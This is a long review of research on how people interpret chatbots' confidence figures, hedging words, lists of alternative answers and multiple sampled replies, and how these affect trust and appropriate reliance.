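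Users can interpret the same confidence percentage in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users and showed them replies with labels such as "85%". Some took the figure as the chance that the reply was right. Others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate, or how closely the reply followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to phrases such as "high confidence", because a number seemed more exact.

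Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but they do show that "85%" needs explaining. "About 85 of every 100 answers like this turn out to be right" would rule out most of the misreadings. A developer can have the model write that only after measuring how often such answers are right.

### What models mean by the same words

On average, models put probability words in the same order as people do but give most of them higher numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) found this by asking 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions. It compared their answers with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people.

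The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. People also disagreed with each other, with some reading "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50. A chatbot that writes "possibly 1889" can therefore leave one user thinking that 1889 is nearly as likely as not and another thinking that it is very unlikely.

The probabilities people assign to opposite terms don't add up to 100%. In the benchmark, their readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%. Suppose a chatbot has to tell a user that the building probably doesn't date from 1889. If it writes "1889 is unlikely", the average reader gives 1889 some probability *u*. If it writes "another year is likely", which seems to make the same claim, the same reader gives the other years 85% − *u*, which leaves *u* + 15% for 1889. The models' readings of the two words add up to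 about 96%, so a model could easily treat the sentences as interchangeable when its readers don't.

In their abstract, Petridis and colleagues describe the models' upward shift as a bias in negative words such as "unlikely", but their results also show a shift for positive words. The shift was about 2 points larger on average for negative words, a difference they treat as suggestive rather than established.

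The number a model gives when asked what "probably" means may differ from how often it is right when it uses the word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how models' use of such words relates to correctness in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They compiled the numbers people assign to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each, and prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to include such expressions in their answers. They then replaced each expression with its human number and checked whether higher numbers went with right answers. The numbers predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems.

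Duan and colleagues also worked out what each expression should mean for a particular model. Their method picks the numbers that minimise

−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*),

averaged over many answers. Here *z* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *c* is the average of the numbers for the expressions in that answer. If a model uses "probably" on its own in 200 answers and gets 180 of them right, the best number for "probably" is 90%, whatever the word means to people. (The full method also pulls words with similar meanings towards each other, because some of them are rare.) A developer could then replace "probably" with "highly likely", which people read as about 90%.

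### Readers' confidence compared with the model's

Most replies contain neither a percentage nor a hedge, so readers have to judge them by how they sound. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Its 301 American participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants did not see.

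People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates matched the actual accuracy less well than the models' own probabilities did. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure of, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on questions like these.

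That can't explain a second gap, in how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often they gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one (guessing would give 50%).

| Model and questions | Model's probabilities | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 78% | 59% |

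The models' probabilities were useful for identifying doubtful answers, but readers received little of this information. These models are old, and newer ones may hedge differently, but an answer stated without any indication of uncertainty still doesn't tell readers how doubtful it is.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. People responded strongly to the wording, giving lower estimates to the less confident versions. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure in the table was 54% for long explanations and 57% for replies that contained only the answer and a statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The long explanations had a median length of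 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest replies had 9. A chatbot that adds three sentences about the architect may therefore make 1887 sound more certain without giving any evidence for the date.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with existing ratings, keeping only those in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, the better match did not make those answers more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subjects and kept the model's choice 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's choice.

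*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar finding from earlier work on other AI systems. Confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-scoring recommendations but did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the system. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who can check it another way, as the engraver can by calling the archive. A participant who can't look anything up can only guess.

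### Calibration judged by the reader's forecasts

If readers add their own errors to what a model writes, it makes sense to test what they end up believing. Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define calibration this way. A reader sees a text *z* and then forecasts the answer to a related question *x*, giving a probability *f*(*x*, *z*). The text is calibrated for its readers if

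P(the forecast answer is right | *f*(*x*, *z*) = *p*) = *p*,

so that 70% of the answers they forecast at 70% turn out to be right. For example, someone who has read a chatbot's history of the building might have to say how likely it is that the builders finished before 1888. The history passes only if forecasts like this one are calibrated, however careful its hedges look.

Band and colleagues trained a model to meet this standard, using simulated readers because human forecasts are expensive. The model's texts also helped real people make better-calibrated forecasts. This improvement held for scientific questions, which were unlike those in the training data. The texts were about as accurate as those from models trained for factual accuracy, or more accurate.

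This definition makes the model partly responsible for how readers interpret its words. If they take "unlikely" to mean 20% and the evidence supports 5%, then "unlikely" is the wrong word, even if it fits the dictionary definition. Choosing "highly unlikely" instead is as honest as translating into a language the reader knows. Misstating confidence for the user's good is different, because it is meant to leave the reader with a false figure. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people also overstate or understate their confidence to get the reaction they want.

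How far users rely on an answer can depend on things other than its stated confidence, such as its length. Suppose a long explanation makes users treat a 70% answer as if it were 85% likely. The model could write "55%" so that they end up at 70%, but anyone who took the figure at face value would be misled. Shortening the explanation would remove the cause of the error and keep the figure true. A reasonable rule is that a model may adjust an answer's wording and length to suit the reader but should not change the stated probability.

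Adjusting the words can only do so much, because readers differ. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right, and each reader arrives at some reading *r*. Measured by the Brier score, the average cost of the misreadings is

(mean of *r* − *p*)² + variance of *r*.

A better word can bring readers' average interpretation closer to the intended probability, but only a word that people agree on can reduce the error from differences between readers. Take a 72% chance that the building dates from 1887, and treat the medians and spreads in the survey table as means and standard deviations. "Probably" then gives a mean squared error of 0.02² + 0.129², or about 0.017, nearly all of it from disagreement between readers. "Highly likely" gives 0.18² + 0.084², or about 0.039, mostly because the word is too strong. Choosing the right word therefore prevents large errors, but after that, stating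 a number reduces error more than looking for a better word.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent a hedge as a range of probabilities that different readers might perceive. They rewrite the reply so that its wording reflects the model's calibrated confidence.

### Trust and reliance

A user can fully understand how likely an answer is to be correct and still act on it badly. Researchers therefore distinguish *trust*, which is a user's attitude towards a system, from *reliance*, which is what the user does with its answers. They usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by counting how often people submit the same answer as the system.

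The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. A user who ignores a chatbot completely never copies its mistakes, but gains nothing from its right answers. Attempts to make users more careful commonly have this problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with three such attempts. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

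### Hedges on medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran one of the first large experiments on how hedges affect reliance. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In one of these three groups, half of the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers hedged replies at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

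| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | |
| Willingness to use it (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges made people agree with the system less and answer more questions correctly. Their belief that it was trustworthy hardly changed, but they became less willing to use it. One participant wrote that it was too "non-committal" to trust.

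Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is weak. Impersonal hedges did not differ significantly from either no hedges or first-person hedges in agreement or accuracy. Agreement also fell more between unhedged and hedged replies in the group shown impersonal hedges (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than in the group shown first-person hedges (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

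Random hedges were able to improve accuracy because the system was wrong half the time, so people often gained by doubting it and looking elsewhere. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered users' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the system was right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong. If those effects held for other systems, random hedges would help only when the system was right less than about 74% of the time (8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0)). Hedging every reply would lower users' accuracy by about 2 points if the system was right 90% of the time, and raise it by nearly 3 points if the system was right half the time. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that systems that are usually right should hedge only doubtful answers.

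The group without AI got the most answers right. Its members used their own internet searches for more than 90% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged replies. Hedging the replies restored most of the accuracy that people lost when they had access to a poor system, but they still followed many of its wrong answers.

### Showing where the doubt is

A hedge at the start of a reply doesn't show which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed uncertainty information helps. The 192 participants saw eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and a second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the answer with its uncertain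 words shaded red.

The shading raised agreement with the model's answer to 73.0%, compared with 67.4% among people who saw no uncertainty information. The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked on the links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less sure of their own answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, though it was lowest, at 61.7%, among people who saw the single score.

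More detail about doubt can therefore make people less careful. They may take a diagram of the reasoning as a sign that the answer was checked, much as one interviewee thought high confidence meant the chatbot had verified its answer. Shading can also mark doubt that is only about wording. If a model gives "finished" and "completed" similar probabilities, whichever word it uses will turn red, although the engraver only needs to know whether the year is in doubt.

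This experiment can't show that the amount of detail mattered, because each group also saw a different kind of display and a differently calculated score. Many of the models' scores were also overconfident. Even accurate details might have helped little if users had no better source to turn to.

### Labels, percentages and sources

Warren and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 5,151 American chatbot users. Each user saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Below the answer, the screenshot showed a confidence label, a more prominent label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed, or nothing.

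Participants rated the answer before and after learning whether it was right. Before they knew, the display made very little difference. Perceived accuracy was 3.77 on a five-point scale when the display showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The gap between right and wrong answers was about the same (3.78 and 3.63), so people barely noticed that one answer told them to water a snake plant every day and another gave five times the usual starting dose of a drug. Once they knew, the type of display no longer affected their ratings.

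Confidence displays could still be useful despite these small effects, because each person saw only one screenshot and had no decision to make. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could learn that its "30%" answers are often wrong, which the experiment couldn't test. It does suggest that people won't understand a display the first time they see it.

A system's certainty can also affect how sure users are of their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, whose confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was more certain and 5.6 when it was less certain. Whether the AI's advice was right affected their confidence about half as much.

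### Warnings about AI in general

Some warnings apply to every answer, like the notice that AI can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that notice with fuller warnings in an experiment on 500 Americans. One group saw only the notice. The others first read a series of cards about risks, each with an example of a bad reply and the reason it was bad. Some sets dealt specifically with health, and some also explained how language models work. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

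The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, a little under half a standard deviation. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how the models work made no clear difference. The researchers had expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot, but average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

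The cards taught people that chatbots can be wrong, but not how to tell when. This fits an older finding in health communication that frightening messages work better when they also explain what to do. A card could, for example, tell users to check any dose against the leaflet in the box. The experiment measured only attitudes, so it can't show whether reading the cards would lead people to follow fewer wrong answers. Confidence in one's decisions is also an ambiguous measure, because someone who has just learned that a familiar tool is unreliable may be right to feel less sure.

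### How an answer can replace "I don't know"

Trust and confidence in an answer matter less if people prefer almost any answer to none. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so following its advice couldn't be sensible use of a reliable tool.

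The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared wrong advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| The same, with a reminder before each question | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, people's average reported confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 with AI advice available, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Part of the drop in right answers came from people who would have known or guessed the answer on their own.

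In the experiments with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, so answering made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. The stakes led people with access to AI to ask for advice less often and give more right answers, but they still almost never declined to answer. In the third experiment, they were right only 17% of the time with money at stake.

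The questions make AI advice look worse than it usually is. GPT-5.5 and other leading models often answered them correctly, except for the hardest one. The groups differed in access to advice and in the stakes, but not in how sure the advice sounded, so it is unclear how much a hedge would have helped. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people followed many wrong answers despite hedges. When a model declines to answer, people have no wrong answer to follow, which is a reason to prefer abstention over a hedged weak guess.

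### Hedges in everyday conversations

Outside experiments, people choose their own questions and can ask the chatbot to explain itself. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 real exchanges, using a language model to classify how each user responded. About three quarters of the exchanges contained a chatbot claim that the user could question and a relevant reply from the user. Users questioned or disputed the claim in 29% of these cases and carried on without doing so in the rest.

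When the AI expressed uncertainty, users more often asked for evidence and more often disagreed, and the link with asking for evidence was slightly stronger. This is roughly what one would hope for, since a user who reads "I'm not certain" ought to ask why. The records can't show that the hedges caused the questions, because a difficult topic could produce both. They also don't show what users did elsewhere, so someone who left to search the web looks the same as someone who believed the whole answer.

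### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Stating the uncertainty in official statistics and scientific facts reduced readers' trust only slightly in van der Bles and colleagues' *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Across five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, they gave some readers a number on its own and others the same number with a statement of uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell mostly when the statement was in words, and a numerical range had little effect on trust. For developers who worry that a chatbot will lose users' trust by admitting doubt, this is another reason to have it give a figure, although readers may judge a chatbot differently from a statistics office.

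How much hedging affects people's attitudes toward a chatbot depends on what researchers ask them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered willingness to use the system by about a third of a point but barely changed beliefs about its honesty and ability. These findings are compatible, since a person can think a system is honest about its limits and still want a better one.

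The effect of stated confidence also depends on whether users learn if the answer was right. When Warren and colleagues told users, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. They report that confident errors reduced trust the most, and one interviewee said that a confident mistake would probably end their use of AI. Part of that larger fall probably occurred because high confidence had raised trust to begin with. In the experiment, however, the confidence level mattered far less than whether the answer was right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a system's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its advice. Sounding confident may therefore increase trust mainly among users who never learn of the mistakes.

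The people who lose trust may be those who trusted AI too much. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, users who knew less about AI trusted it more than other users did when they saw only the standard notice, and the fuller warnings lowered their trust by more. Correcting excessive trust benefits them, even if they use the chatbot less. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people did better without the system, so those who became less willing to use it had good reason.

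Users are worse off when their distrust of doubtful answers spreads to good ones. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions. It has a 98% chance of being right on each of 80 questions and a 60% chance on each of the other 20, where it hedges. Looking up an answer elsewhere takes ten minutes and gives the right one 90% of the time.

| What the user does | Expected errors | Time spent looking things up |
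|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 9.6 | None |
| Looks up only the 20 hedged answers | 3.6 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Stops using the chatbot | 10 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

The second user trusts the hedged answers less and is much better off for it. The third has lost trust in all the answers, and spends far more time and makes slightly more mistakes than someone who believes everything. A questionnaire about overall trust could show a decline for both. The second user goes elsewhere for 20 answers, which the company may see as a loss and a reason to hedge less. Raters' preference for confident replies can also push its models to hedge less.

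## Presenting several answers at once

If the reply is "Probably 1887", the engraver knows that the year may be wrong but not what the right year might be. Including other answers can help, and there are several ways to do it. The table uses the original split, in which 72 of the model's 100 replies give 1887, 19 give 1889 and 9 give some other year.

| Format | Reply | What the user learns | What stays hidden |
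|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant answer with a named alternative | "Probably 1887, possibly 1889." | Which year to prefer, and its main rival | How far apart they are |
| Ranked list with percentages | "1887 (72%), 1889 (19%), another year (9%)." | The odds | Why the model is unsure |
| Unranked list | "1887 or 1889." | The main candidates | That 1887 is nearly four times as likely |
| Separate full replies | "Builders finished it in 1887, after three years' work." / "It dates from 1889, when the mayor opened it." | That the model contradicts itself | The odds |
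| Arguments for and against | "Guidebooks give 1887, but a newspaper reported the opening in 1889." | Reasons the user can check | The odds, unless the reply adds them |
| Broader answer | "The late 1880s." | A range that is very likely right | Which year is likeliest |

The unranked list "1887 or 1889" can leave a user worse off than "1887" alone. If the shares are accurate, an engraver who picks one of the two years at random will be right 45.5% of the time, compared with 72% for one who engraves the most common answer. The list also implies that one of the two years must be right, although 9 replies in 100 give neither.

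### How conformal prediction decides what to list

A developer who wants a model to list alternatives has to decide where the list should stop. A fixed length of three would add a pointless third year for the building and would be far too short for the founding of Valdivia, where ten samples gave ten dates. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that lets the length vary with the model's doubt and promises that the lists will contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the most common version, which works like this for building dates:

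1. Collect questions with known answers, called calibration data. Here they are nine buildings with well-documented dates.
2. Sample the model on each one and compute a score, which is 1 minus the share of samples that give the correct year. A high score means that the model gave the truth little support.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
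4. For a new building, list every year whose own score, 1 minus its share of the samples, is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the correct year's share was 98%, 95%, 90%, 84%, 72%, 60%, 41%, 15% and 3% for the nine buildings. The scores then run from 0.02 to 0.97. For an error rate of 20%, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.85, so the model should list every year with a share of at least 15%. For the engraver's building, it should list 1887 and 1889.

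A different error rate changes the list. At a 40% error rate, the cut-off rises to a 60% share and only 1887 remains. At 10%, the cut-off falls to 3%, which would include a stray year if it appeared in three or more of the 100 replies. At 5%, the formula requires a tenth score but there are only nine, so the method can guarantee that error rate only by listing every possible year. Avoiding this takes at least 19 calibration questions.

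The promise is called the coverage guarantee. If *Y* is the right answer and *C* is the list, then

P(*Y* is in *C*) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new building is no different in kind from the nine others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, and whenever it is, the right year is on the list. This proof holds even if the model's shares are not calibrated, but it requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the ten buildings would not change the probabilities. Calibration data made up of famous landmarks would break this condition if users mostly ask about obscure town halls.

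### What the guarantee says about one building

The guarantee is an average over all the buildings users might ask about and all the calibration data the developer might have collected. It does not mean that the engraver's building has an 80% chance of dating from 1887 or 1889. Suppose half of the questions concern famous buildings, where the lists contain the right year 98% of the time, and half concern obscure ones, where the figure is 62%. The average is 80%, but an engraver working on an obscure building has a 38% chance of getting a list without the right year. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes describe these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, which mistakes the average for an individual probability. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual case. Some versions guarantee it for groups chosen in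 advance, such as obscure buildings, but they need more data.

The choice of calibration data also adds error. With only nine buildings, the true coverage would typically be about 12 points above or below 80%, compared with about 1 point with 999.

For open-ended questions, a list can also miss the true answer because it includes only answers the model generated. In Kirchhof and colleagues' test on search queries, 24% of the summaries of samples lacked the true answer. If the samples lacked it that often, no cut-off could produce a useful list that contains the true answer 90% of the time. If the model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, the list contains only that answer, and the model appears certain.

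### People choosing from conformal sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people. Participants named objects photographed from awkward angles, identified the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. They got no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set, which is a list that grows longer when the model is less certain. The researchers matched how often the two kinds of list contained the right answer. They also left out the model's ranking and probabilities, so only the length of a conformal set could show the model's doubt. The conformal sets averaged 1.7 answers for objects, 2.5 for emotions and 1.8 for names.

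On all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three answers, but they were not always faster than people with no help. A short list may have helped by showing that the model was sure, as Cresswell and colleagues argue, but it also contained fewer wrong answers, and the trial can't separate these effects. Participants practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after each decision, so they could learn what a short list meant. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback. Nobody in the trial saw only the model's top answer, which was right 91% of the time for names, so the results don't show that a list is better than a single answer.

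Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use such a set is underdefined. A calibrated probability leads directly to a decision once the user knows the stakes, but a set gives no indication of which items are more credible. People in earlier studies used sets in different ways, and three engravers who all receive "1887 or 1889" could reasonably do three different things:

- One saw 1889 on the cornerstone and already thinks that year twice as likely as 1887. The set seems to confirm it. Splitting the promised 80% in those proportions gives 53% for 1889 and 27% for 1887.
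- Another has no prior opinion, treats the years as equally likely and tosses a coin.
- A cautious engraver asks what the worst outcome would be for each possible action. Cutting either year could waste $2,000, while calling the archive costs $30, so this engraver calls.

Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that the cautious strategy is optimal for someone who knows only the set and wants to limit the worst expected result. For anyone else, it can lead to worse decisions because it treats an answer that barely made the list the same as the most likely one. The researchers don't conclude that developers should avoid sets, since people may not make ideal use of probabilities either. The engraver who saw the cornerstone has information that the model lacks, so the model's 72% isn't the right probability for that person.

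They also object to judging decisions by accuracy alone, as Cresswell and colleagues did when they compared the lists. If the set for a sore calf is "strain or clot", a person who always picks "strain" will be right 95% of the time but miss every clot.

### Making the answer less precise

A broader answer can cover several possibilities without listing any of them. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a method that makes an answer less specific until it is reliable enough. The method samples 100 replies to a question, groups them by meaning, and starts from the most common answer. It then adds the other answers in steps to form larger sets, and a language model writes one claim to describe each set. It uses questions with known answers to work out what share of the samples a claim must cover to reach a chosen accuracy.

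The method adds answers by closeness in meaning rather than by frequency. If a model's answers to when Brexit happened are mostly 2020 but sometimes 2016 or 2019, the method adds 2019 first, even if 2016 is more common. A phrase such as "around 2020" describes 2019 and 2020 well, but any natural phrase covering 2016 and 2020 would also include the years between. The model that writes the claims has to treat the answers as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes, because it tended to ignore the false ones when the prompt presented them all as facts.

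One test question was where the singer Pepi Litman was born. The most precise answer, Kiev, was wrong, and so was the next, a major cultural centre "in central or eastern Ukraine". The broadest answer, a major cultural and historical centre of Ukraine, was right.

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on SimpleQA's hard factual questions. When its answers were broad enough, the model was right more often than the much larger GPT-4o, which answers about 38% of these questions correctly. This comparison favours the method, because the grading didn't penalise vagueness and GPT-4o was giving precise answers. The more relevant comparison is with the same model declining to answer when it was unsure. Broader answers improved accuracy much more than abstention on SimpleQA and more steadily on real search queries, and every user got some answer. But the answers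 became steadily less informative as they became broader.

Sampling 100 replies and rewriting them is slow, so Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to broaden claims directly. The trained versions followed requests for a given level of confidence better than the original model, which often ignored them. This result is more encouraging than Kirchhof and colleagues' attempt to train a model to summarise its own distribution, but the task is also easier, because the model is given a claim and a confidence level and doesn't have to find the alternatives itself.

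No one in this study used the answers to make a decision, and some of the claims would frustrate a real user. In the paper's opening example, a model with an uncertain answer for the largest American city outputs "a coastal city". This is correct, since New York is the largest by population, but it hides that the model's top answer was Los Angeles. "The late 1880s" is more useful because the possible years are close together and many users don't need the exact one. The engraver does need the exact year, so "the late 1880s, most likely 1887" would be a better answer for that purpose.

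### Showing several complete replies

The easiest way to reveal alternatives is to run the model more than once and show the user every reply. If the model answers the question about the building twice, there is a 52% chance that both replies give 1887, so about half of users would see no sign of doubt. Another 27% would see one reply giving 1887 and one giving 1889, which looks like a tie even though the model gives 1887 nearly four times as often.

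Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people read replies that present several answers in *One vs. Many*. Their 252 participants guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three AI-generated passages. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. Participants then answered three questions about what they had read and rated the AI's ability.

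Disagreement between the passages lowered people's opinion of the AI by about 0.16 standard deviations and raised their comprehension scores by about 0.13, both small effects. The improvement in comprehension depends on a statistical adjustment for how many passages were right and which came first. Without it, people who read conflicting passages scored about the same as people who read consistent ones. Disagreement helped comprehension when people read two passages but had no significant effect when they read three. Lee and colleagues suggest that three passages were too much to read carefully. Many people who saw three seem to have gone with the majority, and one was confident in the answer "Germany" because it "came out twice".

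The experiment also recorded who abandoned their first guess. The table totals the cases where that guess differed from the AI's answer, or from the majority answer when three passages disagreed.

| Passages | Wrong guess, switched to the AI's right answer | Right guess, switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

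A dissenting passage made people more likely to keep their own answer, by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. The numbers are small, but disagreement seems to have reduced reliance in general without making it more appropriate. Participants could not look anything up. Users who can might check when they see the conflict, which would help more.

Lee and colleagues recommend showing one output from models that are right more than 90% of the time and two from less accurate models. In their simulations, however, showing two outputs helped comprehension more as the model became more accurate, so the 90% threshold doesn't follow from those results. They also suggest grouping many outputs by answer and showing passages for the top two answers, with the share of outputs that gave each answer. This would fix the false tie between 1887 and 1889, but they did not test it.

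In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed people ten GPT-4 replies at once. Each of the 19 participants considered one question with a single reply, with ten replies, and with ten replies in which colours marked similar passages. The format had no statistically significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human the system seemed. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

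People in the interviews interpreted variety in a model's answers differently. One participant saw many different answers and concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about", while another thought the variety showed that the model was knowledgeable. People also took agreement between answers as proof that they were correct. One said that getting the same main answer every time would make a Google search unnecessary. This person would believe an error if the model repeated it in every sample.

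One of the questions shows the danger of choosing the most common answer. Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister. Keira is the eldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? Of the ten replies the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the eldest. The right answer, Clarissa, is in the minority. Anyone who rereads the puzzle can see this, so the replies are useful as a prompt to think, but they harm a reader who just goes with the majority.

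### Contradictions and arguments on both sides

A single reply can also signal uncertainty by contradicting itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. Some of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half.

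People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent, so their accuracy was 30.3% and 16.7%. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, which appeared in 3 of the 12 wrong explanations, so people may have doubted those three answers for other reasons. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which also used a chatbot called Theta, found that consistency affected secondary measures of reliance, such as how well people thought Theta had justified its answer, but not their accuracy.

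Developers shouldn't add contradictions on purpose, but software could find and highlight the ones that occur. Links to sources were a more practical aid in the same experiment. When answers came without an explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Explanations without links raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

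A model can also openly argue against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement. Each group had about 25 people.

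| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

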